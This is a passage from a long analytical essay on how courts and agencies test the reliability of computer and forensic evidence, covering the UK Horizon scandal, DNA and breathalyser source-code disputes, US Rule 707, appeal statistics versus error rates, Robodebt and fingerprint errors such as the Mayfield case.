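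Mason relates that the Commission had asked how realistic it was to expect the defence to produce evidence of a fault "without any knowledge of the working of the machine". It answered that courts would ask for very little from a party who could not be expected to produce more, so nobody would be convicted merely for failing to produce evidence they could not get. Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999, with effect from 2000, and the rebuttable presumption replaced it just as Horizon was spreading through the branches.

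The Commission's safeguard depended on judges recognising when a defendant had no access, and in the Horizon cases they mostly did not. Once a defendant rebuts the presumption, the prosecution must prove to the criminal standard that the system was working. But a subpostmaster who does not know what errors the engineers have logged cannot say which records to ask for. Murdoch and other researchers have made this point for years. *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, a briefing note on Bentham's Gaze, a blog by security researchers at University College London, makes it central to the case for reform.

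It is less clear how much harm the presumption itself did. The briefing note states that the Post Office relied on it. But according to *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, on journalist Nick Wallis's website Post Office Scandal, nobody seems ever to have quoted it in proceedings against a subpostmaster. Both could be right, because a presumption can determine who has to bring evidence without anybody mentioning it. In Misra's trial, though, the prosecution did bring evidence from a Fujitsu engineer that Horizon worked.

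Section 69 might not have saved Misra either. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords held that the evidence it required didn't have to come from a computer expert, and that a store detective who knew how the shop's tills worked could give it. Long after section 69 was repealed, Fujitsu staff were still signing statements, in words close to the section's own, that the system had been operating properly, so the prosecution would have been able to supply the required assurance. Misra did not have the error log, and neither section 69 nor the rule that replaced it gave her access to it.

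The briefing note therefore proposes that if a party challenges computer evidence on reasonable grounds, the other side should have to disclose records of known errors, audits of the system, and evidence that error reports were handled properly. If these revealed problems or were inadequate, a fuller examination would follow. The researchers argue that any well-run system already has such records, so producing them should be cheap. The rule would probably have exposed Horizon's faults years earlier, if the Post Office had complied. But the Post Office had already failed in its legal duty as a prosecutor to disclose material that might help the defence, so a new duty would need a court willing to enforce it.

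### Why the presumption has survived

The best argument for the presumption is that most computer evidence is accurate and undisputed. Phone bills, bank statements and till receipts appear in a huge number of cases, and if the prosecution had to call a witness about the software behind each one, trials would take longer and cost more with almost no gain in accuracy. Delay also harms defendants awaiting trial and victims waiting for a verdict. In May 2022 a justice minister declined to review the presumption on similar grounds, saying that it applied widely and that a party with contrary evidence could rebut it.

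Under a later government, the Ministry of Justice reopened the question with *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a call for evidence that closed in April 2025. The ministry asked how hard the presumption was to rebut, and proposed to separate evidence that software generates from evidence that a device merely records. Any reform would cover accounting programs like Horizon, but not text messages, photographs or breathalyser readouts.

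Nearly a year later, Lord Keen was still asking in the Lords what had come of it, and Beamish suspected that ministers had found it too hard to deal with. Baroness Chakrabarti had meanwhile tried to change the law through the Victims and Courts Bill. Her first proposal, Amendment 61, would have brought back section 69, according to Parallel Parliament's record of the February 2026 debate. By March she had replaced it with Amendment 21, which abolished the presumption but let a court admit computer evidence in any of these circumstances:

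- nobody challenged it
- in the court's view, nobody could reasonably challenge it
- the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable.

The first condition answers the objection about cost, since undisputed phone bills would be admitted as before. But it also makes the lack of a challenge enough for admission, so Jo Hamilton's agreement not to blame Horizon would have met it. The amendment told the rule-makers to provide a reasonable opportunity to challenge the evidence, and that protection would have depended on what they counted as reasonable. The second condition was presumably meant to cover evidence so plainly sound that a challenge would be pointless, but a court could also read it as covering evidence the defendant had no means of challenging.

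Baroness Kidron asked how a person harmed by a computer error could make their case "without having proper access to the system", a question the amendment left open. Lord Arbuthnot, another long-standing campaigner, answered the worry about cost with comparisons the minister had sent him. France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authentication. He said none of their criminal courts had ground to a halt. This is decent evidence that stricter rules are affordable, but it doesn't show whether they would have caught a system like Horizon.

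According to Parallel Parliament, Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment after the minister offered to address the problem through the rules of criminal procedure. Arbuthnot gave the minister the benefit of the doubt, but pointed out that this would leave the presumption in place.

Progress since then has been slow. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes these rules, discussed a draft on 1 May 2026. Its minutes, *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026), record members' concern about "potentially severe consequences" if prosecutors had to prove in every case that a computer worked. Members approved the draft, with adjustments, but only so that ministers could consult the peers who had spoken in the debate. The committee's next rules, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, did not change the part on hearsay. They were made on 29 June and have mostly been in force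 since October.

The draft's stated aim was also narrower than Amendment 21: to promote compliance with two sections of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, one on business records and one on machine output that depends on what a person typed in. The second section requires proof that the typed information was accurate, but expressly preserves the presumption that the machine was properly set. Better compliance would help a defendant whose accuser had entered the wrong figures, but would help less if the program had mishandled correct ones.

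Before Horizon, some Post Office branches used Capture, a program supplied on floppy disks. Beamish told the Lords in March that when he first raised the matter, the Post Office said it held no information about Capture, yet it was now opposing the first appeal against a Capture conviction. The convicted woman had died, and her elderly husband was waiting for the outcome.

### When experts read the DNA programs

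American courts have gone further in letting defendants inspect source code, the instructions that programmers write. Several of the disputes concern software for analysing DNA. A crime-scene sample often contains incomplete DNA from several people, and analysts use the software to calculate how many times more probable the sample is if the suspect contributed to it than if a stranger did. The calculation involves many modelling choices, so a defendant cannot check it from the result alone.

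New York City's medical examiner wrote its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), and used it in about 1,350 cases from 2011. The office kept the code secret, and most judges admitted the results. In 2016, in *United States v. Johnson*, federal judge Valerie Caproni ordered the office to show the defence the code. Nathaniel Adams, a computer scientist working for the defence, found a function that sometimes dropped data from the calculation. The office had added the function after validating the program and had not told defendants. In 2017 Caproni let the news organisation ProPublica publish the code.

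One expert with access to the code found that the validation tests had been run on a different version of FST from the one used in casework, which five years of trials had not revealed. The office maintained that FST's results were sound, and the discovery does not prove that FST helped convict an innocent person. By the time the public could read the code, the office had already replaced FST with another program. In 2020, New York's highest court ruled in *People v. Williams* that the trial judge should have held a hearing on whether scientists generally accepted FST before admitting its results, but it upheld the conviction because of the other evidence.

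Mark Perlin, whose company makes a rival program called TrueAllele, has argued against disclosure on the grounds that the code is a trade secret, which a California appeals court accepted in 2015. His other argument, which deserves more attention from people who think access to the code is enough to judge reliability, is that reading the code is impractical. TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines, and Perlin calculated that someone reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years to finish. He argued that it is better to run the program on samples whose contributors are known and count the mistakes.

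Testing a program on samples measures its reliability more directly than reading its code does, and a reader can miss an error in the code. But whoever designs the tests chooses the samples, and the program in use may differ from the one tested, as happened with FST. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered access to TrueAllele's code under a protective order so that the defence could prepare for a hearing on the program's reliability. Errors found in other DNA programs influenced the judges.

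STRmix replaced FST in New York. In 2015, authorities in Queensland, Australia, disclosed that a coding error in STRmix had affected the figures in 60 criminal cases. The developers described the effect as small. They publish the errors they know of and let defence experts see the code under a confidentiality agreement. As a result, STRmix has a longer list of admitted faults than a program whose maker keeps everything secret. This is to its credit, because users can work out whether a published error matters in a given case.

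STRmix has done fairly well in court since. In *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), a federal appeals court overturned a ruling that barred STRmix evidence. Judge Jeffrey Sutton cited a study that compared mixtures with the DNA of 300,000 people known not to have contributed to them. STRmix correctly excluded them 99.1% of the time, and most of its mistakes came with weak match figures. It is debatable whether the 99.1% applied to Gissantaner, whose supposed share of the DNA on a gun was only 7%. In 2016, the presidential science council that reviewed the fingerprint studies concluded that research supported such programs only for mixtures of up to three people in which the smallest contributor supplied at least 20% of the DNA.

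Running a second program on the same evidence is another way to challenge the first when nobody has read its code. In the prosecution of Oral Hillary for a murder in Potsdam, New York, TrueAllele gave an inconclusive result on a DNA sample and STRmix gave one that pointed to Hillary. The judge excluded the STRmix result in 2016 because the local laboratory had not validated the program for its own use, and later acquitted Hillary. The disagreement showed the court that the choice of program could matter as much as the sample, although it did not establish which program was right.

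### Breath testers that survived inspection

Systems have sometimes stayed in use after being inspected. New Jersey's police measure drivers' breath alcohol with a machine called the Alcotest, and in *State v. Chun* its manufacturer, Draeger, eventually let outside firms examine the source code. Reviewers for the defence reported thousands of potential errors and said the code fell short of industry standards. Draeger's reviewers disagreed with them about how much this mattered.

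The state's supreme court ruled in 2008 that the Alcotest was reliable enough to use, subject to conditions. Most of the reported defects were matters of style or had no effect on the reading, but one could make the program calculate the result wrongly when a driver gave a third breath sample. The court ordered a correction to the software and a recalculation in cases already under way. This scrutiny is a much better basis for trusting the Alcotest than the thousands of convictions before it, because a hostile expert had read the code and the court could say which fault mattered and when it would arise. The fault also counts against the Ministry of Justice's plan to leave breathalyser readouts out of English reform on the ground that such devices merely record.

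Minnesota had a similar dispute over another breath tester, the Intoxilyzer 5000EN, in a proceeding that combined thousands of drink-driving cases. Experts examined the code, and the state's supreme court upheld the machine's numerical readings in 2012. The one real problem the trial judge had found was that the machine could wrongly report that a driver had not blown enough air.

These reviews could not detect faults outside the code, such as mistakes in calibration. In New Jersey, police sergeant Marc Dennis calibrated Alcotest machines but skipped the step of checking the test solution's temperature with a separate thermometer. In *State v. Cassidy* (2018), the state's supreme court held that this made results from his machines inadmissible. 20,667 people had given breath samples on them.

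The same problem occurred on a larger scale in Massachusetts. In 2017 a judge there rejected a challenge to the code of a newer Alcotest but found problems with how the state had certified its machines. Defence lawyers then learned that the state's breath-testing office had withheld more than 400 records of failed calibrations. In 2023 the state's highest court held that about 27,000 people who had pleaded guilty or been convicted could seek to reopen their cases. Defendants therefore need access to the maintenance records and the people who keep them, as well as the program.

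### Where the proposed US rule stands

In American courts, an expert witness usually presents the results of DNA programs and must show that the method is reliable under Federal Rule of Evidence 702. The rule does not clearly apply when a party offers a machine's output without an expert. For example, a police officer might run a face recognition search and report a match without knowing how the system works. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same standards to such output.

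The federal committee on evidence rules published the proposal for comment in August 2025. After two hearings and more than 70 written comments, it decided in May 2026 not to go ahead for now. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out a new draft that applies to artificial intelligence instead of all "machine-generated" evidence. A party offering AI output would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, and would have to give the other side notice. In exceptional cases a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

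The explanatory note to the draft comes closer than anything in the English proposals to treating access as part of reliability. Under the note, judges should consider whether people independent of the developer have evaluated the system, whether they and the opposing party can access it, and whether the opponent has received enough information about how and why it works. A developer who refused access would then make its own evidence harder to admit. The redraft would probably not have covered Horizon, however. It defines AI as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, and a running total of a branch's cash is none of these. It also applies only to output that would count as expert opinion if a person gave it, which such a total would not.

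The committee planned to put the draft to technology experts at its autumn meeting. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, from LCJ, a group that represents corporate defendants, refers to an October 2026 symposium on whether the rule is needed at all. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had already reported that no version could take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider AI project.

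Solum (2026), in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, reports a different proposal for filling the gap, from Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt. Courts generally stop witnesses from repeating what another person told them, and Bellin would extend this hearsay rule to what an AI told them. The rule's exceptions would let in AI output that deserves to be admitted. Furman's committee had thought the hearsay rule a poor fit for AI output, because the remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the speaker and nobody can cross-examine a program.

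Some commenters opposed Rule 707 because they saw no problem yet to address. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. The committee had also reasoned from a lack of known cases when it held back a rule on deepfakes, partly because few courts had faced the question, and only fifteen judges who answered a survey reported having dealt with it. Yet Furman's report describes deepfakes as difficult to detect and warns that the unreliability of AI output may be buried in the program. A judge who had unknowingly admitted a convincing fake would have answered the survey the same way as a judge who had never seen one.

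## When people do not appeal or their wins go unrecorded

Insurers and government agencies use software to help make millions of decisions about individual people each year. Anyone who objects can usually appeal without hiring a lawyer or reading source code, which is far easier than contesting computer evidence in a criminal court. Very few people appeal, and an organisation can easily present the low number as a sign that its decisions are nearly always right.

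### Why wrong decisions go unappealed

In 2024, insurers on HealthCare.gov, the US government's insurance marketplace, refused about 85 million claims for treatment by doctors and hospitals in their own networks. Patients appealed at least 262,982 of these refusals, or about 0.3%, according to *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. A 2023 KFF survey suggests one reason for the low figure. Only 40% of insured adults believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, while 51% were unsure and 9% thought they did not.

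People who know their rights may still decide that an appeal isn't worth the trouble. A refused claim for $80 hardly justifies an afternoon of phone calls, and someone who is seriously ill may not have the energy to dispute a much larger one. Others expect to lose, and in the marketplace plans they would usually have been right, since insurers upheld 66% of the refusals that patients appealed.

People are also less likely to object if they don't know a machine made the decision. Someone who believes a trained official studied their file has more reason to accept the result than someone who knows a program applied a crude formula. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, points out that a freedom of information request would confirm that an Australian agency uses automation, but only a person who already suspected it would think to ask. From 10 December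 2026, Australian privacy law will require organisations to disclose in their privacy policies that they use automation, but not to explain how the program works.

Many people don't appeal because the decision was correct. Marketplace insurers gave administrative reasons, such as a duplicate claim or missing information, for 25% of denials, and lack of medical necessity for only 5%. If a doctor's office fixes a mistake and resubmits the claim, and the insurer then pays, the claim is no longer counted as a denial. That is usually reasonable, but if the insurer made the mistake, the record omits a successful challenge.

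### The error rates that fit the same appeals

Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that older and disabled Americans can choose instead of standard government insurance. They often require a doctor to get approval before giving a treatment. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests for approval in 2024. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least in part.

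It is tempting to conclude that about 80% of denials are wrong, or that only the small share overturned on appeal are. The data support neither conclusion. Let a be the share of denials that people appeal, r the share of those appeals that succeed, and u the share of unappealed denials that are wrong. If appeals always reach the right answer, then:

Share of denials that are wrong = ar + (1 − a)u

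Appeal statistics provide the appeal rate (a) and the share of appeals that succeed (r), but not the share of unappealed denials that are wrong (u), which could be anything from 0 to 1. If people appeal 10% of denials and win 80% of those appeals, successful appeals make up 8% of all denials. The total share of wrong denials could then be anywhere from 8%, if the unappealed 90% were all right, to 98%, if they were all wrong.

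| Decisions | Appealed | Reversed on appeal | Possible share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round numbers | 10% | 80% | 8% to 98% |
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% to 98% |
| Marketplace plans, 2024 | 0.3% | 34% | 0.1% to 99.8% |

Even these ranges are too narrow if appeals sometimes reach the wrong answer. KFF notes that a successful appeal may only mean that the first request lacked the required documents, in which case the insurer was arguably right to refuse it. Appeals may also reverse too few decisions, because the first appeal in both kinds of plan goes to the insurer that made the decision.

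The usual reply is that people appeal their strongest cases, so unappealed decisions must be better than appealed ones. If so, u is no higher than r, and the range for the round numbers narrows to between 8% and 80%, but the insurer could still be wrong in most cases. The assumption is also doubtful where people don't appeal because they are ill or have never heard of the appeal process, since neither has much to do with the strength of their case.

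Comparing insurers by their reversals has the same problem. Members of Kaiser's plans appealed 1.6% of denials and won 51% of those appeals, so Kaiser reversed about 0.8% of its denials, compared with 9% for Medicare Advantage as a whole. Kaiser may make better decisions, and it is unusual in running its own hospitals. But an insurer that made appeals more difficult would also reverse a smaller share of its denials, even if its decisions were no better.

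### What a random audit adds

An auditor can estimate u by drawing unappealed decisions at random and having independent experts decide them again. Suppose people appeal 10% of decisions and win 80% of the time, and an audit of 400 unappealed decisions finds that 80 of them, or 20%, were wrong. The estimated error rate across all decisions is then 26% (0.08 + 0.9 × 0.2), with a 95% margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. Without the audit, the rate could be anywhere from 8% to 98%. A sample of 400 is about as informative for four million decisions as for forty thousand, so auditing a larger system need not cost more.

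The inspector general of the US health department did something close to this for Medicare Advantage, sampling from all denials, including those that people appealed. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2022) describes a review of 250 randomly sampled requests for treatment that 15 of the largest insurers denied in one week of June 2019. Reviewers estimated that 13% of such denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules, so the insurers should have approved them. For denied payments, where the treatment had already taken place, the estimate was 18%.

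An earlier study by the same office found that insurers overturned about 75% of the denials that people appealed between 2014 and 2016. The gap between 75% and 13% supports the reply that people appeal their strongest cases, although some of it probably comes from documents that arrived only with the appeal. In 2018, insurers denied 1.5 million requests for treatment and overturned 86,193 of those denials on appeal. If 13% of the denials were wrong, as the audit suggests, then appeals corrected fewer than half of the 195,000 wrong denials.

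None of these figures shows how often algorithms cause wrong denials, because the totals insurers report to the government don't separate decisions that software influenced from the rest. The inspector general's reviewers traced most of the wrongly denied payments in their sample to oversights in manual reviews and to systems that were programmed or updated incorrectly. Since January 2026, the US government has itself been testing technology such as AI for approving certain treatments under standard Medicare in six states.

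The best known dispute concerns nH Predict, an algorithm used in connection with patients' care after they leave hospital. Families have been suing UnitedHealth over it since 2023. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* (Potter, 2026) recounts how their case survived a major challenge, and in March 2026 a judge ordered the company to hand over documents about the algorithm. According to *Your Denial Doesn’t Have to Be Correct* (Zachary, 2026), the plaintiffs allege that more than 90% of denials were reversed *when appealed*, which posts on social media often misreport as a 90% error rate. Even if the allegation is true, it gives only r, the reversal rate among appealed denials. The company's documents could be much more informative if they include checks on denials that nobody appealed.

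### Michigan rechecks its fraud findings

Michigan is one of the few places where an agency has reviewed automated decisions that people had accepted. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the state used a program called MiDAS to accuse people of unemployment insurance fraud, and in most cases no human checked the finding. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that 49,910 people had fraud cases from that period. Appeals had resolved 4,955 cases, and in another 62,784 the person had paid or owed a penalty without appealing. Only about 7% of these cases had gone through an appeal.

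Many of the accused never had a proper chance to appeal. According to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), the state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had failed to give people adequate notice of the accusation, so they could not appeal in time. The agency also used MiDAS to judge cases dating back to 2007, according to Government Technology. Few people could easily prove which weeks they had worked six years earlier.

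By the auditor's count, 92% of appealed fraud findings were reversed. But only 7% of findings were appealed, and without an error rate for the rest, the formula allows anything from 7% to 99% of all findings to be wrong. The agency then reviewed the unappealed findings and reversed 85% of the 40,195 that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator, or about 70% overall. Including the appeals, about 72% of all findings were reversed.

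In Michigan, the findings that people appealed were wrong more often than the ones they didn't (92% against 70%), which again fits the reply that people appeal their strongest cases. But most of the unappealed findings were also wrong, so it would have been a serious mistake to infer that they were sound. Roughly 75% of appeals succeeded in Medicare Advantage and 92% in Michigan, yet about 13% of Medicare Advantage's treatment denials were wrong, compared with 72% of Michigan's findings. Nobody could have predicted so large a difference in error rates from the appeals alone.

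An often quoted figure of 93% comes from an earlier review of some of the cases, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The final figures are lower and concern only fraud. The agency said that most of the people it cleared had received money they were not entitled to, but had not intended to cheat. The agency was reviewing its own work, but it had little reason to exaggerate its mistakes, since it was refunding more than $20.8 million as a result.

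The 44% error rate among cases that an investigator had seen suggests that a human check may not be enough. Partway through the review of these cases, Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported that 72% of the reversals had the same cause. The agency had averaged a person's wages for a three-month quarter over every week in it, so someone who worked for six weeks and then lost the job seemed to have earned wages while claiming benefits. An investigator who accepted the averaged wages would have made the same mistake as the program.

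### Robodebt and the rulings nobody could read

Australia's government made almost the same error on a much larger scale. From 2015, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, it averaged the income that employers had reported to the tax office across fortnights. Suppose a student earned A$13,000 from six months of casual work and then spent six months on benefits with no job. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, the income comes to A$500 a fortnight, so the student appears to have hidden A$500 in every fortnight on benefits. The government demanded an explanation, and if it received none or rejected the one it got, it raised a debt and usually added a 10% fee.

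Carney calculates that the scheme raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people, and that only about one debt in 2,000 reached an independent tribunal. People first had to go through two internal reviews. The department also often declined to issue the formal decision people needed to go to the tribunal, which left them arguing with the department or giving up.

Most people who reached the tribunal won. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024) describes what a royal commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, later found about these cases. Between 2016 and 2022, the tribunal questioned the legal basis for averaging in 431 decisions and accepted averaging in about 114. Challengers therefore succeeded in 79% of these decisions, almost the same rate as in Medicare Advantage. Yet the scheme continued for years, and hardly any of this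 reached the public.

The tribunal had two tiers. At the first, hearings were private, the person with the debt was normally the only party present, and the tribunal did not publish its decisions. At the second, both sides had to appear and the tribunal usually published its decisions. A person who won at the first tier had no reason to go further, so a loss for the department could become public only if the department appealed. It did not appeal any of its losses.

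Carney, the legal scholar quoted above, was the tribunal member in one of these cases. In March 2017 he asked the department to answer specific questions of law and invited it to the hearing. It did not attend, and it left two of his questions unanswered in its written submissions. He ruled that averaging could not prove a debt and was unlawful as a method. The department's lawyers saw no grounds for challenging the ruling. The department's duty to litigate fairly required it to tell the tribunal about the ruling in later cases, but it did not.

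An internal recommendation in May 2018 advised against an appeal because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole scheme. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the royal commission's conclusion that silence had "shielded" the government from bad publicity.

The department argued in its defence that tribunal members disagreed with one another, so it was free to prefer the 114 decisions that accepted averaging. First-tier decisions did not bind later members, and a department that loses one case in good faith can reasonably wait for a clearer ruling. But getting a clearer ruling meant appealing, and the department had not appealed even after hundreds of losses. Even the head of the department never learned of the adverse decisions, and the official who ran internal reviews admitted to the commission that she had never read Carney's,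 as The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reported.

In terms of the earlier calculation, the detection chance was close to zero no matter how often people won, because almost none of their wins appeared in a record that later users could find.

### Settlements that prevent a ruling

The department avoided a court judgment, which would have been public, for as long as it could. Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, and in March a government solicitor advised that she had a "very good" chance of winning. According to InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022), emails shown to the commission reveal that the department then chose to recalculate her debt from her actual income instead of letting the test case proceed. It dropped the debt, and the scheme continued for eight months after the advice.

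Deanna Amato brought the second test case. After she sued, the government recalculated her A$2,754 debt as A$1.48 and wiped it, her lawyers at Victoria Legal Aid (2019) announced. This time the case continued, and in November 2019 the Federal Court declared the debt unlawful. The government began winding the scheme back that month. Alison Byrnes' *Question without notice*, a parliamentary exchange published by a Labor MP, refers to 76 other occasions on which the government cut a debt to zero after someone went to court. That number comes from political opponents of the government that ran Robodebt, so it needs some caution, but the two test cases fit the pattern.

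Accepting such an offer is usually sensible. The claimant gets rid of the debt at once, while a public ruling would mostly benefit other people. The organisation faces many similar claims and can choose which to fight. Suppose 100 people sue it and 50 have sound cases. If it settles with those 50 and beats the other 50 in court, its record will be 50 wins and no losses. It would also have no losses if all 100 cases had been unsound, so under these conditions the likelihood ratio is 1.

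Settlements can leave some public trace, as the settlement of a class action over Robodebt did. Services Australia's *Notice of proposed settlement* (2025) explains that the parties settled the case in 2020 without a trial, so the court never decided the claim that the government had been negligent. But the court had to approve the terms, and the judge who did so in 2021 called the scheme "a massive failure of public administration". In June 2026 the court approved a further A$475 million in compensation. Later claimants learn nothing from a private settlement like the one the Post Office reached with the subpostmaster at Cleveleys.

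### Making tribunal wins public

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the tribunal's successor publish first-tier decisions with significant legal or policy implications, and that the department alert senior officials to them. It also proposed that agencies tell people when they use automation, give them a clear way to seek a review, and let independent experts examine the algorithms. Finally, it recommended a body with the power to audit automated decisions. These audits could supply the missing information about cases that nobody appeals.

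A 2024 law adopted much of what the commission wanted for the tribunal. The new Administrative Review Tribunal must publish decisions that its president considers legally significant. It can make a department attend a hearing, and its president must report systemic problems to ministers. The president can also send an important case to a panel of senior members, whose decisions other members must normally take into account. Kyrou, the judge who headed the old tribunal, thought these powers would have exposed Robodebt's illegality in 2017. He acknowledged that the department could still have avoided a panel ruling by settling on generous terms, but the president could have alerted ministers anyway.

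Carney is more doubtful, because the new powers depend on somebody bringing a case. They worked fairly well in 2024, when a senior panel of the old tribunal found that the department had allocated a person's income to the wrong fortnights. The department suspended recovery of the affected debts reasonably promptly. The new tribunal referred the wider problem to a council for investigation, but the council declined to hold an inquiry. The tribunal did not detect a separate problem with automated penalties for jobseekers, which had not complied with the law since April 2022. The responsible department eventually noticed that problem itself and paused some of the penalties.

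## When courts lack the expertise to test a forensic method

The tribunal members who ruled against Robodebt could check the arithmetic of income averaging themselves, but judges can seldom check forensic evidence this way. To know whether an examiner has correctly matched a smudged print to a finger, a judge needs either the examiner's skill or good data on how often examiners are wrong. For most of the twentieth century nobody had collected that data, so courts relied on the examiners' confidence and on earlier rulings based on that same confidence.

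Nearly every method that police laboratories used built up a clean record in this way. Researchers have since found that some of the methods work fairly well and others barely work at all, but their records in court had looked much the same.

### A hundred years of fingerprint trials

Issues in Science and Technology reports that defenders of fingerprinting liked to ask how the technique could have done so well in court if it did not work. In the Havvard case of 2000, this history impressed Judge Hamilton enough that he called fingerprint identification "the very archetype of reliable expert testimony". Punch and Jurists doubted in *U.S. v. Havvard* (2000) that scientists would support the phrase, but an appeals court upheld the ruling the following year.

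Hamilton was applying a fairly new legal standard. Under *Frye v. United States* (1923), American courts had asked mainly whether experts in a field generally accepted a method. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told federal judges to assess reliability themselves. They could consider whether anyone had tested the method, whether the research had passed peer review, how often it went wrong, what standards governed its use and, as before, whether experts generally accepted it. Hamilton treated the century of trials as satisfying the testing factor.

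Those trials were less independent of one another than their number suggests. When the Illinois Supreme Court approved fingerprint evidence in *People v. Jennings* (1911), it relied on an encyclopaedia article that drew on Francis Galton, the Victorian scientist who championed fingerprints. Bloomberg Law's *Toward a More Critical Application of Daubert in Criminal Cases* points out that two leading federal appeal decisions, one of them in Havvard's case, later cited *Jennings*. Both decisions therefore relied in part on the same encyclopaedia article, so they were not fully separate endorsements of fingerprint evidence.

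In *United States of America v. Carlos Ivan Llera Plaza*, a case in Philadelphia, the prosecution argued that nearly 100 years of trials, with the highest possible stakes, had tested fingerprint identification. Carolina Academic Press' *Fingerprint Evidence* recounts that Judge Louis Pollak replied that *Daubert* called for scientific testing, which is different from testing by opposing lawyers. His first ruling (Pollak, 2002) let examiners describe similarities between prints but barred them from telling the jury that two prints matched. He changed his mind within weeks.

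The prosecution asked Pollak to reconsider, and he heard witnesses. A former Scotland Yard examiner testified that the FBI's tests of its own examiners were far too easy, and Pollak largely agreed. He still did not think that anyone had tested the method scientifically, but in Pollak (2002), *United States v. Llera Plaza*, he reversed his first ruling. He decided that fingerprint examiners had technical rather than scientific expertise and that their profession's acceptance of the method should count. He also noted that the defence had been free to produce examples of mistaken identifications by FBI examiners and had produced none, and he concluded that there was no evidence of an unacceptably high error rate.

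Pollak deserves credit for changing his mind in public. A commentator at FindLaw thought the two rulings showed the justice system at its best, because he had been brave enough to exclude the evidence and then honest enough to admit he was wrong. But the new evidence didn't include a measured error rate, and the lack of known FBI mistakes was informative only if such mistakes usually came to light, which nobody had shown.

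A federal appeals court reasoned similarly in *United States v. Mitchell* on 29 April 2004. The trial judge had held one of the most thorough hearings on fingerprints up to that time, with eleven expert witnesses over five days. According to the State of New Jersey, the appeals court found that the method had a "very low" error rate over "many decades" of use. It also relied on an FBI survey of state agencies as evidence that the profession accepted the method. In the same survey, the FBI had asked the agencies to compare the prints from the case, and several at first found no match. They agreed that the prints matched after the FBI sent them enlarged copies with the matching features marked.

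### The Mayfield match

A week after the *Mitchell* decision, the FBI arrested Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer, over the bombing of commuter trains in Madrid that March. Spanish police had found a fingerprint on a bag containing detonators and sent it to foreign police agencies. An FBI database search returned Mayfield as a candidate, since his prints were on file from a 1984 burglary arrest and from his military service.

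*More Than Zero* (Cole, 2005) describes how confident the examiners were in matching the print to Mayfield. According to the government's affidavit, the FBI's Terry Green considered the match "a 100% identification". The chief of the FBI's fingerprint unit and a retired examiner with over thirty years' experience both verified it. A court then appointed Kenneth Moses, a leading independent examiner, to examine the prints for the defence, and he agreed with the other three. On the same day, Spanish police announced that the print belonged to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. The FBI apologised to Mayfield, who had spent two weeks in custody, and the government later paid him $2 million.

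Unlike most defendants, Mayfield had his own highly qualified expert with access to the images, and that expert confirmed the mistaken fingerprint match. If the Spanish police had stopped looking, the match would have been recorded as one that four examiners had checked.

The four examiners' errors were probably related. A search of tens of millions of prints finds those most similar to the print from the crime scene, so a wrong candidate from a database will resemble it much more closely than a wrong suspect whom police found in some other way. The later examiners also knew what the first had concluded. The psychologist Itiel Dror and colleagues tested the effect of such knowledge on five experienced examiners. They gave each one a pair of prints that he had declared a match in real casework years earlier, and told him falsely that it was the mistaken pair from the Mayfield case. Three now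 said that the prints did not match, one could not decide, and one repeated his original answer. The sample was tiny and the suggestion unusually strong, but it is hard to regard a review by an examiner who knows the first one's answer as a full second challenge.

### The questions lawyers did not ask

Mayfield's case raises the question of how many similar mistakes lawyers had failed to uncover. In *Latent science* (2019), Gary Edmond, an Australian law professor, searched reported Australian decisions from 1900 to 2017 for challenges to fingerprint evidence. Lawyers had challenged it fairly often, but over matters such as whether the police had collected the prints properly or what the judge had told the jury. He found one serious challenge to whether examiners could do what they claimed, and no judge who had required independent evidence of their accuracy. In *Forensic science and the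 myth of adversarial testing* (2020), Edmond writes that nobody asked such questions until 2015.

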